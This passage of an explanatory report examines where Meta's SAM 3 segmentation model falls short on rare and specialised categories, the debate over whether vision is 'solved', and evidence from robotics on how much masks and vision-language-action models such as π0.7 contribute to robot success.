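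SAM may have scored higher on rare categories than on frequent ones because the frequent categories include more small objects, which SAM often missed. Average recall doesn't penalize extra masks, so the test shows only that SAM's proposals usually included a good mask of the rare object. A program looking for an astrolabe, for example, would still have to identify which mask showed it.

The result fits the earlier point that outlining an unfamiliar object is easier than naming it.

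### Naming it

SAM 3 has to match objects to names, and it falls furthest behind people on the slightly less common names in the Wiki-Common part of its benchmark. *SAM 3* reports that the model is well below the human level on both parts of the score, with 0.70 against 0.89 for recognition and 60.9 against 80.1 for location. The location score can be low even when the masks are well drawn, because it counts only masks with a confidence above 0.5. A mask that fits a ballot box perfectly may be left out because the model's confidence in the name is too low.

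The larger Llama models that Meta uses as verifiers raise the Wiki-Common score from about 43 to 52.3, which closes about a third of the gap to the human score of 71.6. They close almost two thirds of the gap on attributes such as "pink rose", so verification apparently helps more with checking a colour than with recognising an unfamiliar thing.

In *Adapting Frozen Promptable Segmenters to User-Defined Taxonomies via Few-Shot Proposal Learning*, Islam and Miller (2026) separated naming from outlining more cleanly. They gave SAM 3 the correct outline of every object, so it only had to assign each object to one of several classes. For SAM 3's class names, they used the best of five wordings, chosen using the correct answers. They compared SAM 3 with a simple classifier trained on labelled images, using the unchanged internal features of SAM 2.1. The scores are Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for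 chance and 1 for perfect agreement.

| Classes to tell apart | SAM 3 | Classifier trained on labelled images |
|---|---|---|
| 10 animals in COCO | 0.940 | 0.392 |
| 20 rare categories in LVIS | 0.927 | 0.605 |
| Cars, by body type | 0.481 | 0.608 |
| Cars, by model | 0.063 | 0.269 |
| 8 similar-looking lines of cultured cells | 0.038 | 0.754 |

SAM 3 had little trouble with the rare LVIS categories, so rarity alone doesn't explain its failures. But choosing among 20 names for an object that someone has already outlined is easier than the Wiki-Common task, where the model must also decide whether the named object is in the picture.

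Fine distinctions were much harder. SAM 3 could often tell a saloon from a van but was almost guessing when it had to identify a car's model. It was also near chance on aircraft, even when it only had to name the manufacturer, which it got right for 10% of them. Always answering "Boeing" would have been right for 22%.

The classifier's score on the cells shows that the pixels contained enough information to tell them apart, and that SAM 2.1's features preserved it. SAM 3 scores each phrase separately, and on these images every phrase returned largely the same cells. The classifier instead learned the boundaries between the classes. It needed 60 labelled images for the cells and 20 for each of the most specific classes of car, so covering a long list of car models would take a lot of labelling.

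Some categories exist only in the user's labels. Islam and Miller sorted the cells of one line into three equal groups by area. SAM 3 had a kappa of 0.125 when they called the groups "small", "medium" and "large", and −0.007 when they called them "type A", "type B" and "type C". The classifier scored 0.722 either way. Nobody could guess what "type A" means without an example, so this failure is weak evidence about SAM 3's visual ability. But a laboratory with its own categories would still have to show the model what they mean.

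### A hundred specialised datasets

The best-known test of unusual categories is RF100-VL, introduced in *Roboflow100-VL* (Robicheaux, Popov and colleagues, 2025). It collects 100 public datasets from Roboflow's platform, with 564 classes, about 164,000 images and 1.4 million bounding boxes in total. The datasets cover aerial images, documents, plants and animals, industry, medicine, sports and a miscellaneous category. A model may have to find defects in wood, tell paper from soft plastic, or distinguish a block from a set in volleyball.

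*SAM 3* reports an AP of 15.2 on RF100-VL when the model receives only the class names. The model scored 61.0 on ODinW13, a collection of 13 datasets that also comes from Roboflow's platform but has more familiar classes. Fine-tuning on about ten labelled examples per class raised its RF100-VL score to 36.5.

SAM 3 scored 15.2 on a collection chosen to be difficult, so the score does not mean that the model fails at 85% of specialised jobs. Robicheaux and colleagues wanted a collection that no model could solve from class names alone, so they removed datasets with common classes and looked for ambiguous names, such as "button", which could be on a shirt or a control panel. (Several of them work for Roboflow, which sells tools for training specialist models.) Even small specialist models trained on all the available labels reached only 54.9 to 59.4, so a realistic target is nearer to 60 than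 to 100. Some of the remaining errors may come from the labels, since volunteers drew many of the boxes and Robicheaux and colleagues say that medical labels are hard to verify.

### How much the labels are to blame

A model can fail on a label even though it can find the object. On a set of microscope images, Islam and Miller found that SAM 3 scored 0.003 out of 1 with the label "nucleus" and 0.742 with "bright spots". *WasteBench* (2026) found a similar but smaller effect with YOLOE, another open-vocabulary detector, on six collections of litter and waste. YOLOE's average AP rose from 0.005 out of 1 with the datasets' official labels to 0.070 with concrete nouns. The older detector OWLv2 reached 0.424 with concrete nouns, so the choice of model mattered more than the wording.

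Islam and Miller also tested SAM 3 on five randomly chosen datasets from RF100-VL. The scores below are F1 scores, which penalise both missed objects and false detections. The middle column uses the prompt wording and confidence cut-off that worked best on the test data, so a real user would usually do worse.

| Dataset | SAM 3, class names | SAM 3, best wording and cut-off | Classifier, 20 labelled images |
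|---|---|---|---|
| Hats and people at pools, from above | 0.052 | 0.354 | 0.188 |
| One product in several package sizes | 0.107 | 0.145 | 0.294 |
| Open and closed pores on leaves | 0.000 | 0.154 | 0.260 |
| Floating litter | 0.237 | 0.253 | 0.196 |
| People in floods | 0.578 | 0.622 | 0.602 |
| Average | 0.195 | 0.306 | 0.308 |

The class names and the default cut-off account for much of SAM 3's failure on swimming pools but little of its failure on package sizes. Better wording can't help much when the classes are several versions of nearly the same box. Five datasets are too few to show how much each cause contributes across RF100-VL, but they include both bad labels and distinctions that SAM 3 cannot make from words.

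Using the labelled images to choose between SAM 3 and the classifier for each class raised the average to 0.328, higher than either alone. A user can therefore use SAM 3 for ordinary things like hats and get labels only for the categories it handles poorly.

### What ten examples can do

General vision-language models have a far larger vocabulary than SAM 3, which might help them on specialised classes. In *DetPO*, Gare, Peri and colleagues (2026) tested them on a 20-dataset subset of RF100-VL, where SAM 3 scored 16.3 from class names. Gemini 3 Pro scored 21.9 from class names, 23.0 with written instructions added, and 23.9 with example images as well. Examples made smaller models worse. Adding them to the instructions lowered the score of an 8-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3-VL from 11.4 to 7.0.

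Their own method uses the examples to improve the description of each class. The language model writes a description, uses it to search the example images, and reviews the worst mistakes. It broadens the description if the search missed an object and narrows it if the search raised a false alarm. In a volleyball dataset, both "attack" and "serve" show a player in the air hitting the ball. The revised descriptions distinguished them by whether the player was at the net or behind the service line.

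This raised Gemini 3 Pro to 26.4 and a larger Qwen3-VL from 11.9 to 21.6, although a separate step that re-scored every box also contributed. Google has since released Gemini 4, so current models can probably score higher than 26.4.

Training on the examples worked much better than describing them. The table compares three of these results with the winning entry in a 2025 competition on the same 20 datasets. The competition winner and Grounding DINO, the detector that often supplies SAM with boxes, were both trained on about ten examples per class.

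| Kind of image | SAM 3, class names | Gemini 3 Pro, improved descriptions | Grounding DINO, fine-tuned | Competition winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aerial | 32.3 | 26.2 | 40.6 | 51.3 |
| Documents | 15.3 | 35.7 | 32.0 | 46.6 |
| Plants and animals | 17.1 | 35.4 | 44.9 | 55.8 |
| Industrial | 13.8 | 23.3 | 41.0 | 62.3 |
| Medical | 2.0 | 3.9 | 35.3 | 42.8 |
| Sports | 14.2 | 28.2 | 30.8 | 41.7 |
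| All 20 datasets | 16.3 | 26.4 | 35.7 | 50.1 |

The winning team's average of 50.1 is not far below what specialist models with full training sets reach on all of RF100-VL. The team achieved this partly by choosing image sizes for each dataset and using a language model to write better prompts. Yu, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Cross-Domain Few-Shot Object Detection*, reached 41.9 on all 100 datasets with a single method and about ten examples per class. They started from a version of Grounding DINO and averaged separate predictions from several of its final layers.

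The fine-tuned scores for Grounding DINO come from *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026), which argues that general models already have much of the knowledge that specialised tasks require. Its method leaves Qwen3-VL's weights unchanged and trains only one to three artificial "words", which are lists of numbers inserted between the picture and the question. This raised the average AP from 10.8 to 14.2. The best of six conventional fine-tuning runs trained 175 million added weights and achieved the same gain, but it also lowered the model's score on a test of general questions about pictures by 35%. The artificial words did not lower that score.

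A gain of 3.4 points suggests that the model had some of the knowledge but ordinary wording failed to draw it out. Still, the fine-tuned Grounding DINO scored two and a half times as high. On the medical datasets, the adapted Qwen model stayed near zero, which the paper attributes to missing knowledge. But Grounding DINO also scored only 0.4 there before fine-tuning, and it reached 35.3 after training on the same few examples. So part of the problem must be that the general model has difficulty learning from ten pictures.

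### Teaching a new domain without human labels

Supporters of general models can reply that the tail is a labelling problem, and that machines can increasingly do the labelling. The best evidence for this is a test in which Meta's researchers removed food and drink from the training data of SAM 3 and its AI verifiers, then tried to teach SAM 3 that domain in three ways.

All three training sets started from pictures a program selected for detailed food concepts. Since SAM 3 couldn't recognize the foods by their detailed names, the program looked up a broader term in an ontology, a structured list of concepts based on Wikidata. For a picture of pierogi, it might prompt SAM 3 with "dumpling" and attach the resulting masks to the name "pierogi". The first set used these masks as they were. For the second, the AI verifiers checked them. For the third, people checked and corrected them.

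The unchecked masks helped only a little. The machine-checked set did slightly worse than the human-checked set at first but caught up as the researchers added more data. The new model eventually outperformed SAM 3 and the verifiers that had together produced its labels. These results required mixing the food pictures with an equal amount of good general data. When the researchers trained on food alone, all three sets gave worse results, and the machine-checked set fell further behind.

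Another experiment in *SAM 3* suggests that training on pictures from the new domain matters. A simplified model trained on machine-labelled general pictures scored a cgF1 of 30.1 on food and drink, while a version trained on the human-checked dataset, which includes food, scored 53.3. On general web pictures, the two versions scored 34.5 and 40.3. Better labels can explain the gap of about six points on general pictures, but probably not the 23-point gap on food.

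Showing SAM 3 an example of the object is a quicker remedy. On LVIS photographs known to contain the object, SAM 3's AP was 54.7 with the category name and 76.0 with a box around one example in the same photograph. Islam and Miller point out that the released image model accepts examples only from the picture it is searching, so a user can't mark one rare bolt and have SAM 3 find it in the next thousand photographs. They also tried a published method for getting around this limit, but using twenty examples instead of one improved F1 by at most 0.013 in six projects.

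### Knowing which domain is missing

In the food-and-drink test, the researchers knew what SAM 3 lacked because they had removed it. A developer who learns about a gap only when the model fails can still repair it, but too late to prevent that first failure.

Meta's data engine can reduce this problem by searching for gaps systematically. A program can work through the 22.4 million entries in the engine's ontology, collect pictures and look for concepts that SAM 3 handles badly, so people don't have to think of rare categories like pierogi themselves. This is a good solution for things that have a name and appear in photographs on the web.

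Collecting more training data helps less with one manufacturer's package sizes or a new kind of scratch on its products. Robicheaux and colleagues argue that some data will always be missing from training, because its owners keep it off the internet or it did not exist when training ended. When Meta extended its data engine to new kinds of images, the AI verifier that looks for missing objects still needed some human labels from each kind.

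Covering more of the tail also brings diminishing returns. With the 10,000 categories from the earlier example, a developer would have to cover about 3,760 to account for 90% of all objects, and another 5,300 to reach 99%. Automatic labelling reduces the work for each category but doesn't change how many there are.

Whether the tail is a serious obstacle therefore depends on whether users can find the gaps in advance and how much damage a failure would do. A manufacturer knows its own products and can label a few dozen examples before it installs a camera, so the tail adds little work. A machine that works in public has to handle whatever it encounters, and its operator may not get the chance to collect examples first.

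### Rare scenes on the road

Driving is the best-known example of such work, and many of its hardest cases are unusual combinations of ordinary things. An event that happens once in a million miles would come up about once a century for a person who drives 10,000 miles a year, but twice a week for a robotaxi fleet that covers two million miles a week.

Recording such events takes a lot of driving. In 2025 the robotaxi company Waymo released a dataset of 4,021 clips, about 12 hours in total, of situations that it says make up less than 0.03% of daily driving. At that rate, collecting as much footage would take at least 40,000 hours of ordinary driving.

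A perception system can fail on a familiar object in an unfamiliar arrangement, as a fatal crash in 2018 showed. An Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road away from a crossing. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and each time the classification changed, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. Its designers had not allowed for pedestrians who cross outside a crossing. The Board named the inattentive safety driver as the probable cause, but the software's failure matches the pattern in the tests above, because it located her without recognising what she was.

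More recent incidents are harder to attribute to perception. In May 2025 Waymo recalled the software in about 1,200 cars because they could hit chains, gates and similar barriers. Thin barriers are difficult to detect, but the software can also detect a chain and wrongly classify it as passable. In December 2025 Waymo issued another software recall after its cars drove past stopped school buses. In an Atlanta case that led to a federal investigation, the car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus. Waymo said the flashing lights and stop sign were not visible from the car's position. The car had evidently detected the bus, which is a common object, so the failure lay either in its view of the lights and sign or in its planning.

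Waymo's record suggests that a system can operate safely without having solved the long tail. A 2025 study by Waymo researchers, covering 56.7 million miles without a human driver, estimated that the company's cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers in the same areas. But these cars use lidar and radar as well as cameras, follow detailed maps and can get advice from remote staff. Their safety record is therefore weak evidence that a general vision model could handle rare scenes from camera images alone.

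## Seeing in order to act: the objection from robotics

The main objection from robotics to the idea that SAM and its successors have nearly solved vision is that a mask shows where an object is in a picture but not how to pick it up. A household robot has to pick things up, whereas a self-driving car mostly has to avoid touching them. To move an object, the robot also has to know how far away it is, what its hidden sides look like, how much it weighs, where to grip it and what will happen when it moves.

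### Unloading a dishwasher

Suppose SAM 3 outlines and names every plate, bowl and mug in an open dishwasher perfectly. A robot that has to put them away is still missing a good deal:

- Distance: a small plate near the camera and a large one farther away can have identical masks. A depth model can supply an estimate, but the usual test accepts anything within a factor of 1.25. For a plate 80 centimetres away, any answer from 64 centimetres to a metre counts as correct, and a gripper that is two centimetres off may miss the rim.
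- Hidden sides: the handle of a mug may be behind it. SAM 3D can guess at what the camera doesn't see, and Caltech's *Georgia Gkioxari Co-Leads Major 3D Perception Model Built on AI* mentions a Meta demonstration that uses it to help robots handle objects. Its low volume scores suggest that these guesses are often rough, though.
- Grip: the rim may be wet, or the gap between two plates too narrow for the gripper's fingers.
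- Weight: a plastic tumbler can look just like a glass one.
- Movement: pulling out one plate may tip the next, and two nested bowls may come up together.
- Progress: once the gripper closes, it may block the camera's view of the plate, so the robot can't easily tell whether it is holding anything.

Only some of these gaps count against computer vision. A person can't see a tumbler's weight either, and finds out by lifting it. But distance, shape and the way objects rest on each other are at least partly visible, and a mask doesn't record them.

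Small errors also add up over a long job. If a robot completes each step 95% of the time and any failure ruins the job, its chance of finishing 20 steps is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

If each plate takes four steps (reach, grip, lift and place), five plates take 20 steps. To put away all five without a mistake in nine out of ten attempts, the robot would need to succeed at 99.5% of the steps.

Retrying greatly improves the success rate. A robot that notices a failed step and tries once more, with the same chance of success, completes 99.75% of its steps and finishes the job 95% of the time. But it has to notice the failure, which often requires vision, and it can't retry after dropping a glass.

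### Sitzmann's case against vision as a separate field

Vincent Sitzmann, who leads the Scene Representation Group at MIT, took the objection much further in an essay of early 2026, *The flavor of the bitter lesson for computer vision*. The title refers to a 2019 essay by the computer scientist Rich Sutton. Sutton's "bitter lesson" is that general methods which exploit more computing power eventually beat methods built on people's ideas about a problem. Sitzmann's argument rests on three premises:

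1. Vision has no fixed output, so nobody can declare it solved.
2. The real test of perception is whether it leads to successful action.
3. Segmentation is an intermediate task, like edge detection, and end-to-end learning will absorb it.

End-to-end learning trains a single network to turn camera images into movements, with no human-designed stages in between. Sitzmann expects this to happen through world models, which predict how a scene will change. Woods (2026), in *The Revolutionary Implications of World Models*, quotes Sitzmann as writing that computer vision "as we know it is about to go away".

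The claim that vision has no fixed output is hard to dispute. The rules of chess define a win, whereas researchers chose masks, boxes and depth maps because they seemed useful. A perfect score on any of these doesn't show that a model has captured everything there is to see. But language has no fixed output either, and general models still took over most of the work of specialised ones. So even if there is no point at which vision is completely solved, a model could still do nearly everything people ask of it.

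History supports the comparison with edge detection. Vision programs once started by tracing edges because researchers assumed that recognition depended on them. Neural networks then learned their own features from the pixels, and hardly anyone now supplies edges by hand. In Sitzmann's view, a robot's network may learn to represent something like outlines internally, but nobody will need to draw, label or score them.

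This argument gives little support to either side of the debate about SAM. If it is right, better masks could never amount to solving vision, and vision will also disappear as a separate field. SAM's trouble with rare objects or thin structures would then matter about as little as the flaws of an old edge detector. A critic who wants the field to spend the next decade fixing those failures can't accept the claim about masks and ignore the one about the field's future.

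Sitzmann doesn't think the replacement is ready. "Pixels don't control a robot," he told Woods about video generators. His group used one to generate a video of a person picking up a mug, then tracked the hand in the video and had a robot copy its path. He also compares these models to goldfish, because they forget whatever is out of view. A dishwasher robot with that problem would lose track of the cupboard each time it turned round.

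### The reply from Brown

Brown IVL, a vision laboratory at Brown University, answered him in February 2026 with *The flavor of the bittersweet lesson for computer vision*. The paper mainly disputes the premise that action is the test of a vision system. Engineers use cameras to measure things precisely, film-makers use them to create effects, and cognitive scientists use them to record how animals behave. None of these uses requires the vision system to act.

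Sitzmann's supporters could answer that somebody eventually acts on the result, as when a surgeon removes a tumour that a model has outlined. This answer preserves his premise but weakens his conclusion about segmentation. The surgeon wants the outline itself, so the mask is the final output rather than an intermediate step that a larger learned system could absorb.

In its reply, Brown IVL also defends three-dimensional data, which Sitzmann had called a hand-crafted representation, by arguing that 3D shape is a physical property that instruments such as CT scanners can measure. It suggests that models may need less 3D data than image data, since some 3D generators learned from fewer than a million objects while image generators learn from billions of pictures. This comparison is weak because one 3D object contains far more information than one photograph and takes far more work to make.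 Some of the 3D models also started from networks already trained on ordinary images, as Brown IVL acknowledges.

The Brown reply is more pessimistic about robots than Sitzmann is. It grants that end-to-end learning may be enough for navigation or simple picking and placing, but compares today's best robot hands to a dog's jaw. It argues that single-camera videos don't record enough about contact and force to teach fine handling, no matter how many are used for training. If so, no vision model could provide everything the dishwasher robot lacks, and part of it will have to come from touch sensors or simulation.

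The two sides agree on more than their titles suggest. The Brown reply concedes that many supposedly fundamental tasks are turning out to be what it calls "Girshick's fake tasks", after Ross Girshick, one of SAM's developers. The argument continued in June 2026 at a workshop at CVPR, a leading computer vision conference. The programme, *Bitter and non-bitter lessons*, lists a talk with the same title as Sitzmann's essay and another called "Mid-level vision is dead; long live mid-level vision!". Mid-level vision covers outputs such as masks and depth maps, which lie between raw pixels and decisions.

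### Masks in working robots

If Sitzmann is right, robots that learn from enough data should get little use from masks. So far, developers still use them, though often before the robot is switched on.

On 21 April 2026, researchers at the University of Pittsburgh presented a prototype wheelchair with a robotic arm. Pittwire (2026) reports that it can climb kerbs, open doors and carry a drink. According to Meta's *Reimagining Independence* (2026), SAM labels pictures of cups, door buttons and kerbs taken from many angles, and the team trains a small detector called RF-DETR on the results. The wheelchair uses this detector to find objects, so SAM contributes mainly to the training data. The team plans to integrate SAM 3.1 more directly. Meta has an interest in promoting its models, and its account gives no figures for how often the arm succeeds.

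Training the same robot with and without masks is a better way to find out what they contribute. Ding, Ma and colleagues did this in *Foundation and Small Models Coordination for Visuomotor Policy Learning* (2026). They trained two versions of a small policy, the program that turns what a robot senses into movements. One version learned from ordinary camera images. The other learned from images in which SAM 3 had outlined the robot and its target, and software had painted each in a fixed colour on a black background. For tasks in which shape matters, the software shaded the target by its estimated depth instead.

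Each version learned from 20 demonstrations per task on a real robot arm. The researchers then changed how the surroundings looked. Each figure in the table is the percentage of 60 attempts that succeeded.

| Task and input | Familiar surroundings | First change | Second change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Touch the marker with an X, camera images | 61.7 | 21.7 | 25.0 |
| Touch the marker with an X, masks | 88.3 | 83.3 | 81.7 |
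| Close a cabinet, camera images | 85.0 | 45.0 | 48.3 |
| Close a cabinet, masks and depth | 81.7 | 78.3 | 75.0 |

The masks made little difference to closing the cabinet in familiar surroundings, but they prevented most of the collapse in performance when the surroundings changed. Part of the benefit came from discarding the objects' real colours. In a simulated test with a microwave door in new colours, the policy succeeded 85.3% of the time when it saw the masked objects repainted, and 12.7% when it saw them in their real colours. A policy trained on a few dozen demonstrations can easily learn to depend on a colour that is irrelevant to the task.

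Ding and colleagues fine-tuned SmolVLA, a compact model already trained on many robot recordings, but its success rate on the microwave task still fell from 64% to between 4% and 8% when the tabletop changed colour. With masks and depth, it stayed above 75%. This is a small piece of evidence against the view, held by believers in the bitter lesson, that more data would solve this problem too, and that a robot trained in hundreds of kitchens might be unaffected by the colour of a microwave. However, SmolVLA is tiny by current standards, so a larger model may be less fragile.

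Their experiments also support the basic objection about masks. In a simulated cube-lifting task, a policy that saw only the cube's mask succeeded 7.3% of the time. When the image also showed the robot's gripper, the success rate rose to 98.7%.

SAM 3 can't be relied on to find that hand. In one simulated task, its mask of the gripper had an IoU of 0, which rose to 0.99 after Ding and colleagues trained it briefly on images from the task. *Flow as Flow (2026)* reports that when SAM 3 was prompted with "end-effector", the engineers' term for the tool at the end of a robot arm, it outlined the arm instead. The team then labelled 300 images to train a more specialised model. This failure is another example of the long-tail problem, in which the prompt was a specialist term for a common object.

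Other tests also suggest that outlines are useful. *Shadow (2025)* reports that policies lost nothing when a plain mask replaced the robot's own pixels. Success at stacking with a real robot rose from 70% to 76%, though the difference may be due to chance. In *Towards Fine-Grained Object Manipulation (2026)*, policies guided by SAM 3 had the best overall success rates on a real robot. *RoboMP-DINOv2 (2026)* uses masks to mark the important objects but leaves the whole picture visible, so that a mask doesn't hide something the robot turns out to need.

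*Mask World Model* (2026) reports the most interesting result for Sitzmann's argument. It trains a model to predict how the masks of the robot and the relevant objects will change, but the robot receives only camera images when it runs. On four real tasks, including opening a drawer and pouring, the system succeeded in 67.5% of trials. After training on the same 50 demonstrations per task, a system that predicts ordinary images succeeded in 23.8%, and Physical Intelligence's π0 in 38.8%. With 80 trials per system, differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance.

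This system absorbs segmentation in the way Sitzmann describes, because no separate program draws masks while the robot works. But the robot learned much more efficiently by using people's idea of which objects matter. According to the bitter lesson, such ideas stop helping once there is enough data, though fifty demonstrations are far too few to test that.

### From camera images to movements

The direct alternative to masks is the vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and an instruction and returns robot movements. Physical Intelligence, an American start-up, has produced one of the best-known series. Its π0.7 model of April 2026, described by Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, works as follows:

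1. It receives images from up to four cameras, a few seconds of earlier frames and the positions of the robot's joints.
2. A vision-language model with 4 billion weights, based on Google's Gemma 3, processes these together with the instruction.
3. A smaller network turns the result into the next 50 movements, about one second's worth on most of the company's robots.
4. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25 of them, then switches to a newer plan.

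No step in π0.7 produces a mask or a list of objects, but its training data still include the older vision task of locating objects. π0.7 can also work towards a picture, drawn by an image generator, of what the scene should look like a few seconds later, such as a fridge with its door open. These pictures were critical to its success when the robot had to move food from a microwave to a fridge, the reverse of what it had practised. So even this model sometimes benefits from an intermediate image that people can inspect.

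How much of a robot's ability comes from general visual knowledge? Physical Intelligence tested this on π0.5, an earlier model from April 2025, by leaving out parts of its training data. The model had to tidy rooms, and to put named objects of unfamiliar kinds into a drawer. These are the success rates that Physical Intelligence reports:

| Training data | Tidying tasks | Unfamiliar objects |
|---|---|---|
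| Everything | 83% | 94% |
| Without web images and text | 82% | 74% |
| Without earlier data from other types of robot | 67% | 49% |
| Without data from stationary robots in many homes | 57% | 31% |

The web data helped only when the objects were unfamiliar, which makes sense if it helps by connecting names with appearances. Data from other robots mattered in both tests, and it mattered more than the web data. A model trained on the whole web but on little robot data would recognise a colander but would not be very good at picking it up.

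π0.7 does better on a wider range of jobs. Ai and colleagues put its success rate above 90% for many tasks it trained on. For new tasks, or familiar tasks on a new robot, the rate is between 60% and 80%. They also tried it in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were new to it, with sequences of three to six instructions, and it followed far more of them than its predecessors did. At 70% per task, however, a robot would complete four new tasks in a row only 24% of the time.

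In one test, π0.7 had to fold shirts with a pair of heavy industrial arms for which it had no laundry data. It succeeded 80% of the time. Ten experienced operators who controlled the same arms remotely, and had also never folded a shirt with them, succeeded 80.6% of the time. Because the operators were new to the task and the arms were awkward to use, the result doesn't show that π0.7 folds as well as a person using their own hands, but it does suggest that much of the remaining difficulty lay in the arms.

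It is hard to tell which tasks are new to a model trained on so much data. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) describes a test of loading a sweet potato into an air fryer with a robot. The company had collected no demonstrations of the task, but a search of the training data found two recordings of a robot closing an air fryer. Given a single command, π0.7 did part of the job after a few failed attempts. It did much better when a person talked it through the steps.

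In an early air-fryer experiment, a robot's success rate rose from 5% to 95% after half an hour spent improving how the task was explained to it, according to a researcher quoted in BusinessGhana's *Physical Intelligence a hot robotics startup says its new robot brain can*. The cameras, arms and model stayed the same, so the robot could already see the air fryer well enough and move precisely enough to use it.

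Google DeepMind's rival series includes Gemini Robotics 2, released in July 2026, which controls a humanoid's whole body with a single model. Constantin's *Google DeepMind’s Gemini Robotics 2 controls whole humanoids* (2026) notes that its dexterity still lags. It removed a light bulb 92% of the time, according to the Chinese outlet 观点新媒体's *谷歌DeepMind推出Gemini Robotics 2 实现全身控制拆灯泡成功率92%* (2026). Version 2.5 followed in November, and Parada's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) presents it as more dexterous, reliable and safe.

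However, Google hasn't merged everything into one network. Hansen and Xu's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026) describes a companion model, released the same day as Gemini Robotics 2, that understands video and coordinates tools and robots. The Chinese carmaker Xpeng and its university partners separated perception further with GroundingPI, a model that only perceives. It marks objects with points and boxes, and it averaged 73.7% on 34 perception benchmarks, against 71.5% for GPT-6 Astra, according to Le Fil Robotique's *GroundingPI* (2026). DoNews' *小鹏联合北大港大发布具身感知基座模型GroundingPI* (2026) reports that in simulation it halved the cost of the demonstrations a robot needed. If that carries over to real robots, there will be a practical reason to train perception separately for some time.

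Most of the success rates above come from the companies that built the models, and other tests can give very different results. On the MolmoSpaces benchmark, π0.5 scored 20.5%, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Robotics & physical AI*. That figure comes from Multiverse Computing, which was promoting its own compressed version of π0.5 that scored 30.8%.

### Failures of seeing and failures of moving

A robot that drops a plate may have misjudged where the plate was, or it may have located the plate correctly but gripped it badly. Only the first is a vision error. Several studies have tried to separate the two.

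In *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101*, Yu and Qiu (2026) ran 320 trials with a cheap tabletop robot arm and four models, each trained on 100 demonstrations per task. π0.5 did best, with an average success rate of 56%. It moved a pen across the table in 95% of trials and packed snacks into a box in 55%. But when it had to put a pink block on a plate and remove the others, it succeeded in only 2 of 20 trials, and the other models did no better.

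Finding a pink block is easy for any modern vision model. Yu and Qiu recorded unstable grasps in all 18 of π0.5's failures on the pink-block task, and in 5 of them the model also misinterpreted the situation. Over all four tasks, 91% of its failures involved an unstable grasp and 46% involved a misinterpretation of the situation. Yu and Qiu conclude that execution is the dominant problem.

The categories overlap, so these percentages don't show how much each cause contributes to the failures. One example of a wrong idea is a robot that carries on as if it were holding an object after the grasp has failed. The bad grasp may be a problem of control, but failing to notice it is largely a problem of perception. Missing such errors also makes long tasks harder to finish. π0.5 recovered from 31% of its failures, the best rate of the four. If a robot with a 95% success rate per step recovered that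 often, its chance of finishing 20 steps would rise from 36% to only about 50%.

Other studies also attribute most failures to causes other than perception, but each separates perception errors from other errors differently. *In-Context VLA (2026)* attributes each failure to the earliest stage that went wrong. Most of its system's remaining failures came from imprecise movement in cluttered scenes, and perception errors were rare. The system can switch to other ways of perceiving when one fails, so the result may not hold for robots without this backup.

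*HumanCLAW (2026)*, which had vision-language models control a simulated human body, states that perception "is not the bottleneck". In one breakdown of the failures, 38% came from searching the scene badly and 23% from overlooking a target that was in view. Models also stopped too far from their goal or sat down where there was no chair, which the paper classes as failures of body awareness. Many vision researchers would say that judging the distance to a chair is what vision is for, and that deciding where to look is part of seeing.

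In *APT (2026)*, π0.5 failed all 20 trials that required it to carry out a chain of instructions. The failures were all in following language, and none was physical. In 12 trials it got the task wrong, for instance by switching to the next step at the wrong time, and in 8 it went for the wrong target. The test was designed to show the benefits of a method for following instructions better, so such errors were probably more common than they would be elsewhere.

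Recognition can still be a serious problem for weaker models. *VLAN (2026)* tested vision-language models on navigation and checked whether they had named the obstacle correctly. The small model Qwen2.5-VL-3B named the obstacle incorrectly and then failed in 63.4% of its runs. In another 23.3%, it named the obstacle correctly but still failed. It had therefore misnamed the obstacle in about 73% of its failures. These errors may not have caused the failures, since a weak model can be bad at both recognition and navigation for the same reason.

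Much of the disagreement is about what perception includes. If it means finding and naming objects, as SAM 3 does, these studies suggest that it is seldom the main limit on the better robots. That supports the robotics objection, because better masks would then fix few of the failures. If perception also includes judging distance, detecting contact and checking whether the last movement worked, many of the failures listed under control or reasoning are failures of vision, and vision is far from solved.

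A simulator could help settle this. Researchers could give a robot the exact position and shape of everything around it, change nothing else, and count the remaining failures, which no improvement in seeing could remove.

### Seeing in time

A robot also has to see quickly, with whatever computer it can carry. Zhang, Qi and Zheng (2025), in *Experiences from Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation*, allowed 40 milliseconds for each cycle of sensing, computing and moving, or 25 cycles a second. The original OpenVLA, a model with 7 billion weights, ran at three to five cycles a second. A later version meets the limit by generating its movements in parallel instead of one piece at a time, and π0 can run at 50 cycles a second.

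On a mid-range graphics card, Ding and colleagues needed about 30 milliseconds to outline the robot and its target with SAM 3 and another 52 to estimate depth, which together is about twice the 40-millisecond limit. This was fast enough for touching a marker or closing a cabinet, where nothing moves unless the robot moves it.

Vision-language-action models partly compensate for the delay by planning ahead. Ai and colleagues trained π0.7 to cope with delays of up to 240 milliseconds between an image and the movements based on it. In that time, a glass that slips from the gripper falls 28 centimetres. The delay comes from the computation, so a faster camera wouldn't help.

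Large models may not fit on the robot. π0.5 ran out of memory on a small robot computer with 8 gigabytes, according to AIAIAI.FYI. In October 2026, Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* offered customers models that run in the company's data centres and send commands to the robot over a network. That may suit a warehouse with a good connection. The Pittsburgh team wants its wheelchair to work without one, so its models have to run beside the user on battery power. Meta says the engineers sometimes accept slightly less precise outlines in return for speed and stability.
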